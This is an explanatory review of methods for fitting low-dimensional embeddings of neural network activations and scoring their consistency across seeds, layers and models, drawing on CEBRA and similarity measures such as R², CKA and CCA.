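# Consistency of learned activation embeddings across seeds, layers and models

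## Activation embeddings and what it means to refit them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one, and the numbers in these intermediate lists are the network's activations. GPT-2 medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 24 layers, each of which produces 1,024 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Patterns are hard to see in lists this long, so researchers compress them into far fewer numbers, usually between 2 and 32, that keep some property of the originals. The compressed version is called an activation embedding. The network that supplied the activations is the source model, and the procedure that compresses them is the encoder, which is often a second, much smaller neural network.

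Fitting an embedding involves choices and usually some randomness. What a researcher can conclude from the resulting picture depends on whether it stays the same after refitting with a different random seed, with different settings, or on the next layer up.

Most large language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a blog post that plots GPT-2 and LLaMa activations, describes it as a channel that every component reads from and writes to. Because the vector has the same number of dimensions throughout the network, its values after layer 3 and after layer 20 are points in the same space, and it makes sense to draw a line between them.

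A random seed is a number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Developers use one seed when they train the source model, to set its starting weights and the order of the training text. Researchers who later fit an encoder to the trained model's activations use another, to set the encoder's starting weights and draw samples. "Three seeds" in a paper may refer to either kind, and varying one tests something very different from varying the other.

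### Following a path through a network

Much of the interest in two- and three-dimensional embeddings comes from wanting to watch a computation unfold, for example by holding the input fixed and following a token through the layers. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, recorded the activation of each chunk's last token after every layer of GPT-2 medium, and plotted 1,000 of these paths in three dimensions. The paths formed a tight bundle around a common route. In a copy of the model with its weights reset to random values, they ran straight and almost parallel, so the shape of the bundle comes from training. It depends less on meaning, since strings of random tokens followed a similar route nearby. Three dimensions capture only a small part of what the model uses, since when the researchers kept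 only the leading directions after each layer, they needed about 256 to recover most of the model's next-token prediction.

The other way is to stay at one layer and move along the text. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) does this word by word, fitting a straight line to the activations of the last few words and measuring how far the next word lands from it. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, took one residual-stream vector per sentence while a model reasoned its way through a problem. The models in Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, reason in hidden vectors without writing anything down, for six steps, and projections are about the only way to look at the steps at all. That team ran every experiment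 with the single seed 42. Others can therefore reproduce the plots exactly, but nobody learns from this whether seed 43 would have given the same ones. (The team's numerical measures come from the full vectors, so they do not depend on the projections.)

Some low-dimensional pictures need no fitted encoder. *Representations in Motion* (2026) uses three axes chosen in advance, such as the difference between a model's average activations when it follows an instruction to be honest and when it follows one to lie. These axes have a known meaning and involve no encoder seed. However, they show only what the researcher thought to look for, which is why people fit embeddings.

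### The main ways to embed

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. It has an exact solution, so refitting it to the same data returns the same axes, apart from arbitrary flips of sign. Its weakness is that the first few axes may capture little of the variation. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had converted to 768-dimensional vectors. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, and the plot showed little clear structure.

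t-SNE and UMAP give up on overall distances and try to keep neighbours together. Both start from some initial layout of points, pull together those that were neighbours in the original space, push all points apart, and stop when the layout settles. UMAP pulls harder, which gives tighter clusters. The layout can settle in many different arrangements, so different starting positions can produce different embeddings, and in any of them the distance between two clusters means little. De Bodt and colleagues, who are on the whole friendly to these methods, advise using two- and three-dimensional plots to suggest hypotheses and then testing the hypotheses by other means.

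An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle layer. Its first half compresses each activation vector into a few numbers, called the embedding, and its second half, the decoder, reconstructs the vector from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error. Reducing this error does not by itself make the embeddings from two fits similar, because a flexible decoder can undo a bend in the embedding as well as it can undo a rotation. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that optimal fits are close to one another, up to rotation, reflection and shift, provided the decoder hardly distorts distances and the network's final outputs are the same each time.

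Contrastive encoders learn from pairs. The researcher decides which samples belong together, and training moves the embeddings of those samples close to each other and away from the rest. CEBRA, the method that Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022) introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* for recordings from animal brains, lets nearness in time or an outside label, such as the animal's position, define the pairs. Harrasse and colleagues carried the idea over to language models. Their positive pairs are neighbouring sentences of one solution, and their negatives are sentences far apart in it or from other problems. For a sample with embedding z, a positive partner z⁺ and negatives z⁻, the encoder minimises

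−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ]

where the dot product z·z⁺ measures how closely two embeddings point the same way and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss depends on small differences in similarity.

### When two embeddings count as the same

Two equally good fits can have entirely different coordinates because the formula contains only dot products. Applying the same rotation to every embedding leaves the dot products, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so training doesn't favor any orientation. Two embeddings are usually treated as the same if one can be mapped to the other by z′ = Az + b, with the same matrix A and shift b for all samples. A must be invertible because otherwise the map could discard information, for example by flattening a ring onto a line and losing one of its two coordinates.

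Schneider and colleagues embedded recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, of rats running back and forth on a 1.6-metre track. The embedding formed a ring, with the outward run on one side and the return on the other. If a refit rotates the ring by ninety degrees, mirrors it or stretches it into an ellipse, it still counts as the same embedding, because every point has moved by the same rule. The order around the ring is unchanged, and points that faced each other across the middle still do. Now suppose a refit cuts the ring into four arcs and rejoins them in the order one, three, two, four. This is a different embedding, and no choice of A and b can undo the change, because arcs that used to face each other are now side by side. The result is still a ring, and a reader could not tell the two plots apart with the colours removed, so a comparison has to follow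 individual samples from one embedding to the other instead of only matching outlines.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish stricter standards of sameness: up to any invertible linear transformation, up to a rigid one (rotation, reflection and shift), and up to reordering the axes and flipping their signs. A rigid transformation preserves distances, but a linear one can stretch the embedding and change which of two points is nearer to a third. So if two embeddings agree only in the loosest sense, claims about the order of points on the ring may carry over from one to the other, but claims about nearest neighbours may not.

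### Five comparisons under one name

Papers use "consistent" or "stable" for at least five different comparisons.

The narrowest way to refit an activation embedding is to fit the encoder again from a new seed, keeping the activations, method and settings fixed. If the results disagree, the fitting procedure can reach more than one solution, and the published picture shows only one of them. This check is uninformative for exact PCA, which doesn't depend on a seed, but it is useful for UMAP. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports repeated UMAP fits in which the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, the two main kinds of transformer component, always fell into separate regions. But the plot's appearance was less stable, and in some of the LLaMa runs a few outliers squashed all the other points into a corner.

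A refit can also keep the activations fixed and change the encoder's settings, such as the number of dimensions, the temperature or the length of training. If the resulting embeddings disagree, part of what they show reflects the settings. This is not necessarily a fault. De Bodt and colleagues compare such parameters to the focus of a microscope, because different values reveal different structure. But a consistency score applies only to the settings used to produce it. Schneider and colleagues note that CEBRA can score higher on consistency with more dimensions, and they chose parameters for their comparison across rats by optimising the average consistency between runs.

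Refitting on another layer changes the activations but keeps the source model, the inputs and the recipe for the encoder. If the embeddings from two layers disagree, the network may have reorganised the information between them. The disagreement may also be seed noise, since each layer needs a new fit, so the variation between seeds on one layer has to be known first. Agreement is partly built in, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, avoid refitting by fitting one projection at layer 0 and applying it unchanged to every later layer. This gives all the layers common coordinates, but along directions that suited the first. Sarfati and colleagues found that the leading directions in GPT-2 medium turn a little with each layer.

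A researcher can also retrain the source model from another seed, keeping its architecture and training data. The raw activations of the two models will usually disagree. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) covers nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different seeds. From the third block upward, a sparse autoencoder (one with a wide middle layer in which few units are active at a time) fitted to one copy reconstructed the activations of the others less accurately than guessing the average activation would. After a rotation fitted to each pair of models, it recovered 85 to 99% of the variance. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) similarly reports that the subspace in which activations concentrate had nearly the same geometry in two 12-layer Pythia models but a different orientation. Changing either the starting weights or the order of the data was enough to change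 that orientation. Disagreement is worrying if it remains after the best linear transformation, because it would mean that the structure in the embedding is an accident of one training run or that the encoder failed on one of the copies.

Few papers on activation embeddings compare models trained from different seeds, although such models are public. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention develops during training, used nine released seeds of Pythia-14M. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) shows UMAP plots with the same overall shape for four training seeds, but it plots susceptibilities, which measure how parts of the model respond to shifts in the data, rather than activations.

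When the source model is of another size or family, little stays fixed besides the input text and the embedding recipe. Depth, width, training data and tokenization may all differ, so it is hard to attribute a disagreement to any one of them. Agreement, if real, would be more impressive than in the other comparisons. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in early tests, averaging the activations of all tokens gave a similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs. One token near the start of the text had an activation so large that it dominated the average, and the researchers had to exclude the first position. Two models with this quirk could look alike regardless of what either has learned.

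### Three views of what agreement proves

The questions are whether an activation embedding refitted in one of these ways stays the same up to a linear transformation, and what it means if it does. One view is that agreement across refits is evidence that the embedding is a good one. Schneider and colleagues did the most to spread this view, by putting the word "consistent" into CEBRA's full name. A second view, which uses vocabulary from Nelson and colleagues, is that agreement shows only that a procedure is repeatable, since a method can return the same wrong answer every time. A third view is that an embedding should be tested by intervention. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this by pushing a model's activations along a fitted surface and measuring the effect on its output.

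## How agreement between two embeddings is scored

The usual consistency score is the R² of a linear regression from one embedding to the other. Suppose two fits have embedded the same n samples. Write the first embedding as a matrix X, with one row per sample and one column per dimension, and the second as a matrix Y. Subtract the mean from each column, so that a mere shift makes no difference. The regression looks for the matrix B that brings YB as close as possible to X, and

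R²(Y→X) = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that some linear map turns Y into X exactly. A score of 0 means that the best map does no better than guessing the average of X for every sample.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) gave this formula in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* and said they knew of nobody who had used it to compare neural networks. Schneider and colleagues later made it the main measure of consistency for CEBRA. They ran the algorithm ten times with the same settings and regressed every run on every other. The ten runs form 45 pairs, but each pair gets two scores, for a total of 90, because R² depends on which run is used to predict the other.

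### The two directions of R²

Suppose an embedding places four points at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and a refit loses the second axis and places them at 1, −1, 0 and 0. The refit can be predicted perfectly from the original, so R² is 1. Predicting the original from the refit recovers only the first axis, which holds half the variance, so R² is 0.5. Someone who saw only the first R² would think the two embeddings were equivalent, even though the refit has merged two of the four points.

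This asymmetry has confused users. When Owenxz asked on CEBRA's discussion board how the software computes its scores, the reply explained that each entry in the matrix is a regression from one embedding to another. The two directions can differ, and people who don't care about the difference can average them. Here the average would be 0.75. Two equally rich, somewhat noisy embeddings could also average 0.75, so a paper should report both directions.

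R² also depends on how the target's variance is distributed. If we stretch the original tenfold along its first axis before dropping the second, the first axis holds 200 of the 202 units of squared length. The one-dimensional refit then predicts the original with an R² of 0.99, even though it is missing an entire axis. An R² of 0.9 is therefore ambiguous, because there may be a little noise everywhere or a dimension with a tenth of the variance may be missing. Some software computes a separate R² for each axis and averages them, which would give 0.5 in the stretched example, so papers should say which method they use.

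### Six other scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the samples' coordinates correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair of directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The squared correlations are often averaged into a single score, which counts every pair equally, however little variance it carries. Two variants address this: SVCCA drops low-variance directions before running CCA, and PWCCA gives less weight to directions that account for less of the original embedding.

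Orthogonal Procrustes analysis is less permissive. It allows only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, and measures how well the embeddings match after the best combination of these.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, takes the dot product of every pair of samples (rows) in X, does the same for Y, and measures how well the two sets of dot products align. With ordinary dot products, this is called linear CKA. The same number can be computed from the columns, which is the form in the table below. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates the distances between samples in one embedding with those in the other. Nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler still. It counts how many of each sample's k nearest neighbours in one embedding are also among its k nearest in the other.

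Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, defined a measure based on a technique called PLS-SVD. It rescales every axis to unit variance, computes the correlation of each axis of X with each axis of Y, and averages the singular values of the resulting matrix. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions.)

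In the table, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries of M, ‖M‖∗ is the sum of its singular values, and m is the smaller of the two embeddings' dimensions. Shifting an embedding doesn't change any of the scores.

| Score | Formula | Unchanged by | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-regression R², from Y to X | 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² | Any invertible linear map of Y; rotation, reflection and uniform scaling of X | Low-variance dimensions of X; dimensions that only Y has |
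| CCA (mean square) | (ρ₁² + … + ρₘ²) / m | Any invertible linear map of either embedding | How much variance each direction carries; extra dimensions of the larger embedding |
| Procrustes correlation | ‖YᵀX‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Low-variance dimensions |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Low-variance dimensions, more so than Procrustes |
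| RSA | Correlation of the distances d_X(i,j) and d_Y(i,j) over all pairs of samples | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; with rank correlation, anything that keeps the order of the distances | Fine local structure, because most pairs are far apart |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Average over samples of (shared neighbours) / k | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling; anything that keeps each sample's k nearest neighbours | The large-scale arrangement |
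| PLS-SVD | (σ₁ + … + σₘ) / m, from the correlation matrix of the axes | Rescaling of individual axes; it is 1 if the rescaled embeddings are rotations of each other | Relative size of the axes; the result can depend on the choice of axes |

The four points show how far these scores can differ. If we compare them with a copy stretched tenfold along the first axis, the matrix YᵀX has 20 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Linear CKA is (400 + 4) / (√8 × √40,004), or about 0.71, and the Procrustes correlation is (20 + 2) / (2 × √202), or about 0.77. The last column of the next table shows the same comparison with the copy that lacks the second axis.

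| Score | First axis stretched tenfold | Second axis dropped |
|---|---|---|
| R², original to copy | 1 | 1 |
| R², copy to original | 1 | 0.5 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| PLS-SVD | 1 | undefined |
| Procrustes correlation | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| RSA (rank correlation) | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Linear CKA hardly distinguishes the stretched copy from the copy that lost an axis. A tenfold stretch puts 99% of the variance on one axis, so the distances are almost the same as if the other axis were gone. Yet a researcher could still recover both original coordinates from the stretched copy without error. R² in both directions clearly separates the two cases. CCA gives a perfect score even when an axis is gone, because it divides by the smaller number of dimensions. The zeros for RSA are partly due to the example, which has only six distances and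 a lot of symmetry, and larger samples would rarely give such extreme scores. PLS-SVD gives 1 for the stretched copy only because the stretch runs along a coordinate axis. If it ran along the diagonal, rescaling the axes could not undo it and the score would fall to 0.77.

The ranking of the scores changes when the disagreement lies in a minor dimension. Suppose two embeddings share their first axis exactly, but their second axes, which account for a tenth of the variance, are uncorrelated. Linear CKA is then 0.99, R² and the Procrustes correlation are 0.9, and CCA is 0.5. Whether CKA or CCA describes the agreement better depends on whether anyone intends to interpret the second axis.

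Nearest-neighbour overlap fails in another way, because it can stay high when the large-scale order changes. If we cut a ring of 100 evenly spaced points into four equal arcs and rejoin them in the order one, three, two, four, as in the rat embedding example, only points near the cuts change neighbours. With k = 10, the overlap is still 0.91, although the R² is about 0.35 in both directions. A high overlap therefore supports claims about which samples lie close together, but not about the order of the arcs.

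Nearly all of these scores handle curvature poorly. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes-based measures are poorly suited to representations on strongly curved surfaces. For example, one fit might spread the samples evenly along a straight line from −1 to 1, while another bends the line into a parabola, placing each sample t at (t, t²). The samples are in the same order in both. Linear regression from the parabola to the line gives an R² of 1, but regression from the line to the parabola gives 0.79, because a linear map cannot produce the bend. For this reason, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions against reading a rise in one similarity score as convergence in every aspect of geometry.

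### Agreement by chance

Regression finds some agreement even between unrelated embeddings. Once the column means are zero, n samples can vary in n − 1 independent directions, and a regression with p predictors can match whatever the target does in p of them. An unrelated target spreads its variance evenly over all n − 1 directions on average. So the expected R², computed on the same samples that served to fit the map, is

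p / (n − 1)

With 3 dimensions and 1,000 points, this is about 0.003, which is negligible. With 32 dimensions and 100 points, it is 0.32. With 32 dimensions and 33 points in general position, the fit is perfect regardless of the data.

Kornblith and colleagues proved a more general version of that last case. Any score that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value to all representations of full rank once they have at least as many dimensions as there are samples. Raw activations easily reach this point. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 numbers per layer, so 1,000 tokens are too few for such a score to distinguish between full-rank representations. Low-dimensional embeddings usually have far fewer dimensions than there are samples, which is an advantage of comparing embeddings with R² instead of comparing the activations behind them.

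The usual remedy is to fit the map B on one set of points and compute R² on another. An accidental fit makes predictions on new points worse, so unrelated embeddings score at or below zero. With 32 dimensions, 100 fitting points and normally distributed data, they score about −0.5 on average. A negative score means that the fitted map predicts less accurately than always guessing the average.

Points held out when training the encoders may still be used to fit the linear map between their embeddings. The demonstration notebook for iTuna, a software package that refits a model several times and scores the consistency, trains five CEBRA models on the first 80% of a rat recording and reports consistency on both that part and the remaining 20%. The score on the remaining 20% measures how well the encoders agree on activity they never saw, but it can still reflect chance fit unless the linear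 map was also fitted on other points. Splitting by time, as the notebook does, is sensible for both recordings and text, because adjacent time bins or tokens resemble each other and a random split would put near-duplicates on both sides.

iTuna's notebook offers a consistency above 0.9 as a sign of reliable embeddings. As a rule of thumb this needs the number of dimensions and samples beside it. It may also need a look at the average itself, because the notebook's settings include each model's comparison with itself. If those perfect scores enter the mean, five models whose real pairwise agreement is 0.875 reach 0.9.

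*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives chance levels for several other scores. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the expected value between unrelated embeddings is k/(n − 1), whatever the number of dimensions. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 points, that is 0.01. In the four-point example above it is 0.67, so the overlap of 0.75 there is only slightly above chance. For CKA and Procrustes, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples.

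They also proposed a correction that works for any score and needs no formula. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each sample in X faces the wrong partner, and compute the score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times. Take as the cut-off τ the value that only 5% of the scores exceed, and replace the observed score s by

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or by zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.34, for example, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.24, and a perfect score stays at 1. In simulations with independent random data the corrected scores stayed at zero while the raw ones rose with the number of dimensions.

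The correction assumes that the samples are interchangeable, but tokens from one passage and time bins from one run are not. Shuffling them individually destroys the smoothness that makes two unrelated curves look alike, so the cut-off is too low. Gröger and colleagues advise using only shuffles that preserve the dependence between samples. For a time series, one way is to shift one whole recording in time relative to the other.

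Picking the best of many comparisons raises chance agreement further. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers, and the highest of 576 chance scores is well above their average. One can correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers of one model, finding the best pair again, and comparing the observed maximum with the maxima from many such shuffles. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, a widely discussed trend toward agreement between vision and language models largely disappeared under CKA but remained under nearest-neighbour overlap. Trying many encoder settings and reporting the most consistent one can raise chance agreement in the same way.

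### Embeddings that share no samples

All of these scores require knowing which row of Y corresponds to which row of X. This is trivial for two refits on the same activations, and easy when two networks or two animals receive the same input. Schneider and colleagues used the Allen Institute's recordings of mice watching the same film, so they could regress one embedding on another moment by moment. Two language models given the same text can be compared token by token if they split it into the same tokens.

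The recordings of rats on the track were harder to compare because each of the four rats ran in its own session and at its own pace, so the 500th time bin of one recording had no counterpart in another. Schneider and colleagues therefore matched the recordings by position. They divided the track into 100 equal bins for each running direction, averaged the embedding vectors in each bin, and rescaled each average to length 1, since CEBRA's embeddings lie on a sphere. If a rat's bin was empty, they filled it from the two bins next to it. Then they regressed one rat's 200 averages on another's.

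The software follows the same procedure. CEBRA's *Metrics* documentation describes a consistency function with two modes, one for runs on the same data and one for different datasets. Only the second requires labels. According to the *Helper functions* documentation, the alignment step first converts the labels of all datasets to a common set of values, 100 by default, then reduces each embedding to those values.

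Averaging removes everything that varies within a bin. Suppose two animals have two-dimensional embeddings whose first axis follows position. The second axis follows running speed in one animal and fatigue in the other, with equal variance and no relation to position. In the bin averages, the second axis is close to zero everywhere, and R² approaches 1. If the samples could be matched individually, R² would be about 0.5. The score after alignment measures only whether the embeddings arrange the label in the same way, so it is not comparable to the score between runs, though papers sometimes report both as "consistency".

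Rescaling the averages to length 1 also hides how scattered the vectors in each bin are. If half the vectors in a bin point 60 degrees to one side of some direction and half point 60 degrees to the other, their average has length 0.5, a sign that the bin is badly scattered. After rescaling, that average is indistinguishable from the average of a bin whose vectors all point in that direction.

Binning also raises the R² expected by chance, because the regression then has only one point per bin. CEBRA's documentation illustrates its function with two random embeddings of 1,000 samples, one with 5 dimensions and one with 8. If they are compared as runs, without binning, predicting from the 8-dimensional embedding should give an R² of about 0.008 by chance. After alignment to 100 bins, it should give about 0.08. For three-dimensional embeddings and 200 bins, the chance R² is only 0.015 if the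 bins are independent. But neighbouring stretches of track have similar averages, so the 200 bins are equivalent to far fewer independent points, and the true chance level is higher.

### Any linear map, or rotations only

The scores differ mainly in which transformations leave them unchanged, and researchers disagree about which ones should. The argument for ignoring any invertible linear map goes back to Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who used CCA to compare networks in 2017. A neural network layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, so applying an invertible map A to the activations and its inverse to the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged. On this view, a score that changes when the network's behaviour does not is measuring only the choice of coordinates. A similar practical argument applies to embeddings, because a linear decoder makes the same predictions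 whether it is fitted before or after the map. A theorem about contrastive and similar models, covered in its own section below, also supports ignoring these maps.

Kornblith and colleagues replied that a score should ignore only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. They argued that gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes what a network learns next, while rotating them does not. They also found that the amount of variation along each direction is not accidental, since networks trained from different random starts on the same images had similar leading principal components. Distances in activation space have also proved useful in practice, for instance in transferring the style of one picture to another. A score unaffected by linear maps discards this information, so it gives the same value to two networks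 that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest. This objection applies to embeddings with 2 to 32 dimensions. Their further objection, that such scores break down when dimensions outnumber samples, hardly applies to embeddings this small.

Even treating rotated embeddings as equivalent can be too permissive. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of word embeddings in which each axis is a scale between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these embeddings would mix the scales and destroy their meaning.

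Nielsen and colleagues propose that, for each model, a score should be unaffected by exactly those transformations that leave the model's output probabilities unchanged. For the models they study, these are linear maps of a particular kind. They multiply the embedding by a matrix of the model's output vectors before applying PLS-SVD, so that the result is the same for all linearly equivalent models. They say that they do not regard their measure as the right one and that the question is open.

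Their criterion gives different results for different encoders. The contrastive loss described earlier, which uses one encoder for both members of a pair, stays the same when the embeddings are rotated but changes when they are stretched along one axis. So if two refits differ by a stretch, at least one of them probably stopped short of the optimum, and R² will not show this. For an autoencoder, whose decoder can undo bends, the criterion is far too lenient, because it would count two embeddings related by an arbitrary bend as the same.

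Both kinds of score are quick to compute. The square of the Procrustes correlation is the share of variance explained after the best rotation and scaling, so it can be compared with R². For the stretched points, it is 0.60, while R² is 1. If the two numbers are close, the dispute over which to use does not affect the result. If they are far apart, the embeddings agree only after stretching, and claims about distances or clusters should not be based on that agreement.

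Benchmarks have not identified a single best measure. The most extensive, ReSi, covers 14 architectures, each trained from 10 seeds on 7 datasets of images, text and graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used it to compare new measures with 24 existing ones. One group of ReSi's tests checks, across all 45 pairs of the 10 seeds, whether the pairs that a measure rates as less similar also differ more in accuracy or in their output probabilities. The paper notes that a measure's performance depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) instead evaluates measures by how well they distinguish families of models. A measure can do well on that test by detecting differences in architecture, which doesn't help determine whether two seeds of one encoder have produced the same ring.

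## The view that agreement across refits validates an embedding

In *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, the journal version of the CEBRA preprint, Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) argue that dimensionality reduction is "useful only when obtaining consistent results and discovering robust features". They criticise a common practice in biology, in which researchers plot their recordings with t-SNE or UMAP, see clusters and interpret them. When the researchers add data from a second animal, the clusters can shift because of small differences between the animals or the recording set-ups.

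An embedding that changes from run to run is poor evidence about the brain, since the brain data stayed the same. Agreement between animals is more convincing than agreement between runs, because it is harder to get by accident. Electrodes pick up different neurons in every rat, so the raw recordings share no coordinates. If embeddings fitted to each rat separately still match, a natural explanation is that the rats' brains represent the task similarly.

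The supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* also makes a practical argument. Neuroscientists often feed embeddings into linear regressions, which perform equally well on linearly equivalent embeddings, so it doesn't matter which run the researcher keeps. Agreement also makes it reasonable to average runs. For a benchmark of recordings from a monkey's reaching movements, Schneider and colleagues trained 48 CEBRA models with various settings, rotated the embeddings of the best 45 into alignment and averaged them. The average set a new record for decoding the hand's velocity.

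Schneider and colleagues choose between models by their consistency, how well they fit, and how well one can decode behaviour from them. They are best read as holding that consistency is necessary, and that consistency across animals is positive evidence of shared structure.

### How CEBRA works

For the rats on the track, the input to CEBRA is the number of spikes each neuron fired in successive 25-millisecond bins. At every training step, the algorithm draws reference samples from the recording, each with one positive and many negatives. The user decides how the algorithm chooses the positives.

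In CEBRA-Time, the positive sample comes a fixed time after the reference sample. For the rats, this interval was ten bins, or a quarter of a second. This version uses no information about behaviour.

CEBRA-Behaviour uses labels to choose the positive. If the label is a category, the positive is any sample from the same category. For a continuous label such as position, suppose that the reference comes from a moment when the rat was 0.80 metres along the track and running right. The algorithm picks another moment at random and looks up how far the rat moved in the quarter-second around it, say 0.10 metres. It adds this to 0.80 and searches the whole recording for the rightward sample closest to 0.90 metres. That sample may come from a different lap, many minutes earlier. Training therefore pulls together the activity from all laps at similar places.

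A hybrid version combines the two. In the rat example, three of its five dimensions were shaped by both behaviour and time, and the other two by time alone.

The negatives are usually random samples from the whole recording. Users can also make the embedding ignore a factor, such as which animal a sample came from, by drawing both positives and negatives evenly across its values. The factor then no longer helps to tell positives from negatives, so the encoder learns to discard it.

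The encoder for the rat data is a small convolutional network with five layers, which combine 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3 neighbouring time steps, so each output depends on ten time bins. A last step rescales the output to length 1, which puts every sample on the surface of a sphere. A three-dimensional CEBRA embedding therefore has only two degrees of freedom, and Schneider and colleagues compare it with two-dimensional embeddings from other methods. Users can also skip the rescaling and work in Euclidean space.

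For a reference x, a positive y⁺ and negatives y₁ to yₙ, training minimises the average of

−ψ(x, y⁺) + log Σᵢ exp ψ(x, yᵢ), where ψ(x, y) = φ(f(x), f′(y)) / τ

This is a form of the InfoNCE loss. The encoders for the two members of a pair are f and f′, which are the same network when all the data come from one session. The similarity φ is the dot product on the sphere, or the negative squared distance in Euclidean space. The first term falls as the positive moves closer to the reference, and the second falls as the negatives move away. The only difference from the contrastive loss given earlier for language models is that the sum leaves out the positive.

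When the temperature τ is small, the few negatives closest to the reference dominate the sum, and when it is large, all negatives count about equally. Schneider and colleagues varied τ between 0.1 and 3.21 on the rat data and found that this changed the embedding's appearance more than its consistency.

The loss also measures fit. If the labels are unrelated to the neural activity, the encoder can do no better than give every pair the same similarity ψ. The loss is then −ψ + log(n·exp ψ) = log n, or about 6.24 for the 512 negatives used with the rats. Subtracting log n from the loss gives a score that is zero for a useless embedding and negative for a useful one.

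The score is lowest when ψ(x, y) equals the logarithm of how much more often y occurs as a positive for x than as a negative, plus a term that depends only on x. It then equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of positives and negatives, a standard measure of how different they are. If the positives for each reference are spread evenly over a tenth of the recording, for example, the lower limit is −log 10, or about −2.3. An embedding on the sphere may be unable to reach this limit. With a temperature of 1, its similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the score cannot fall below −2 whatever the labels. Scores are therefore comparable only between models with the same temperature and type of output.

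Schneider and colleagues use the score to compare hypotheses about what a brain area represents. On the rat data, position combined with direction gave a lower loss than either label alone, which fits existing knowledge of the hippocampus.

### Simulated neurons with a known cause

Nobody knows the correct embedding for recordings from real brains, so Schneider and colleagues began with simulated spikes. For each of 15,000 samples, they drew a label c at random between 0 and 2π, then a two-dimensional point from a normal distribution with mean (c, 2 sin c) and variances 0.6 − 0.3|sin c| and 0.3|sin c|. These points, scattered around one wave of a sine curve, were the hidden cause of the spikes. A randomly initialised neural network turned each point into firing rates for 100 neurons, and random noise turned the rates into spike counts.

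They ran each method 100 times and computed the R² of a linear regression between the embedding and the true points. CEBRA-Behaviour scored significantly higher than t-SNE, UMAP and pi-VAE, a type of autoencoder that also receives the label (p < 0.001 for each). In further simulations with other kinds of noise, including one with a short refractory period after each spike, CEBRA again scored higher than pi-VAE and varied less from run to run.

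If every run recovers the true points up to a linear transformation, the runs must also agree with one another. So in this simulation the embeddings were both repeatable and correct.

However, the label made the task easier. The true points have a total variance of about 5.9, and the sine curve, which depends only on the label, accounts for about 5.3 of it. An embedding that reproduced the curve and ignored everything else in the spikes would have an R² of about 0.90. The comparison with pi-VAE is fair in this respect because pi-VAE also had the label, but t-SNE and UMAP did not, so the comparison with them is less informative.

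### Four rats on a track

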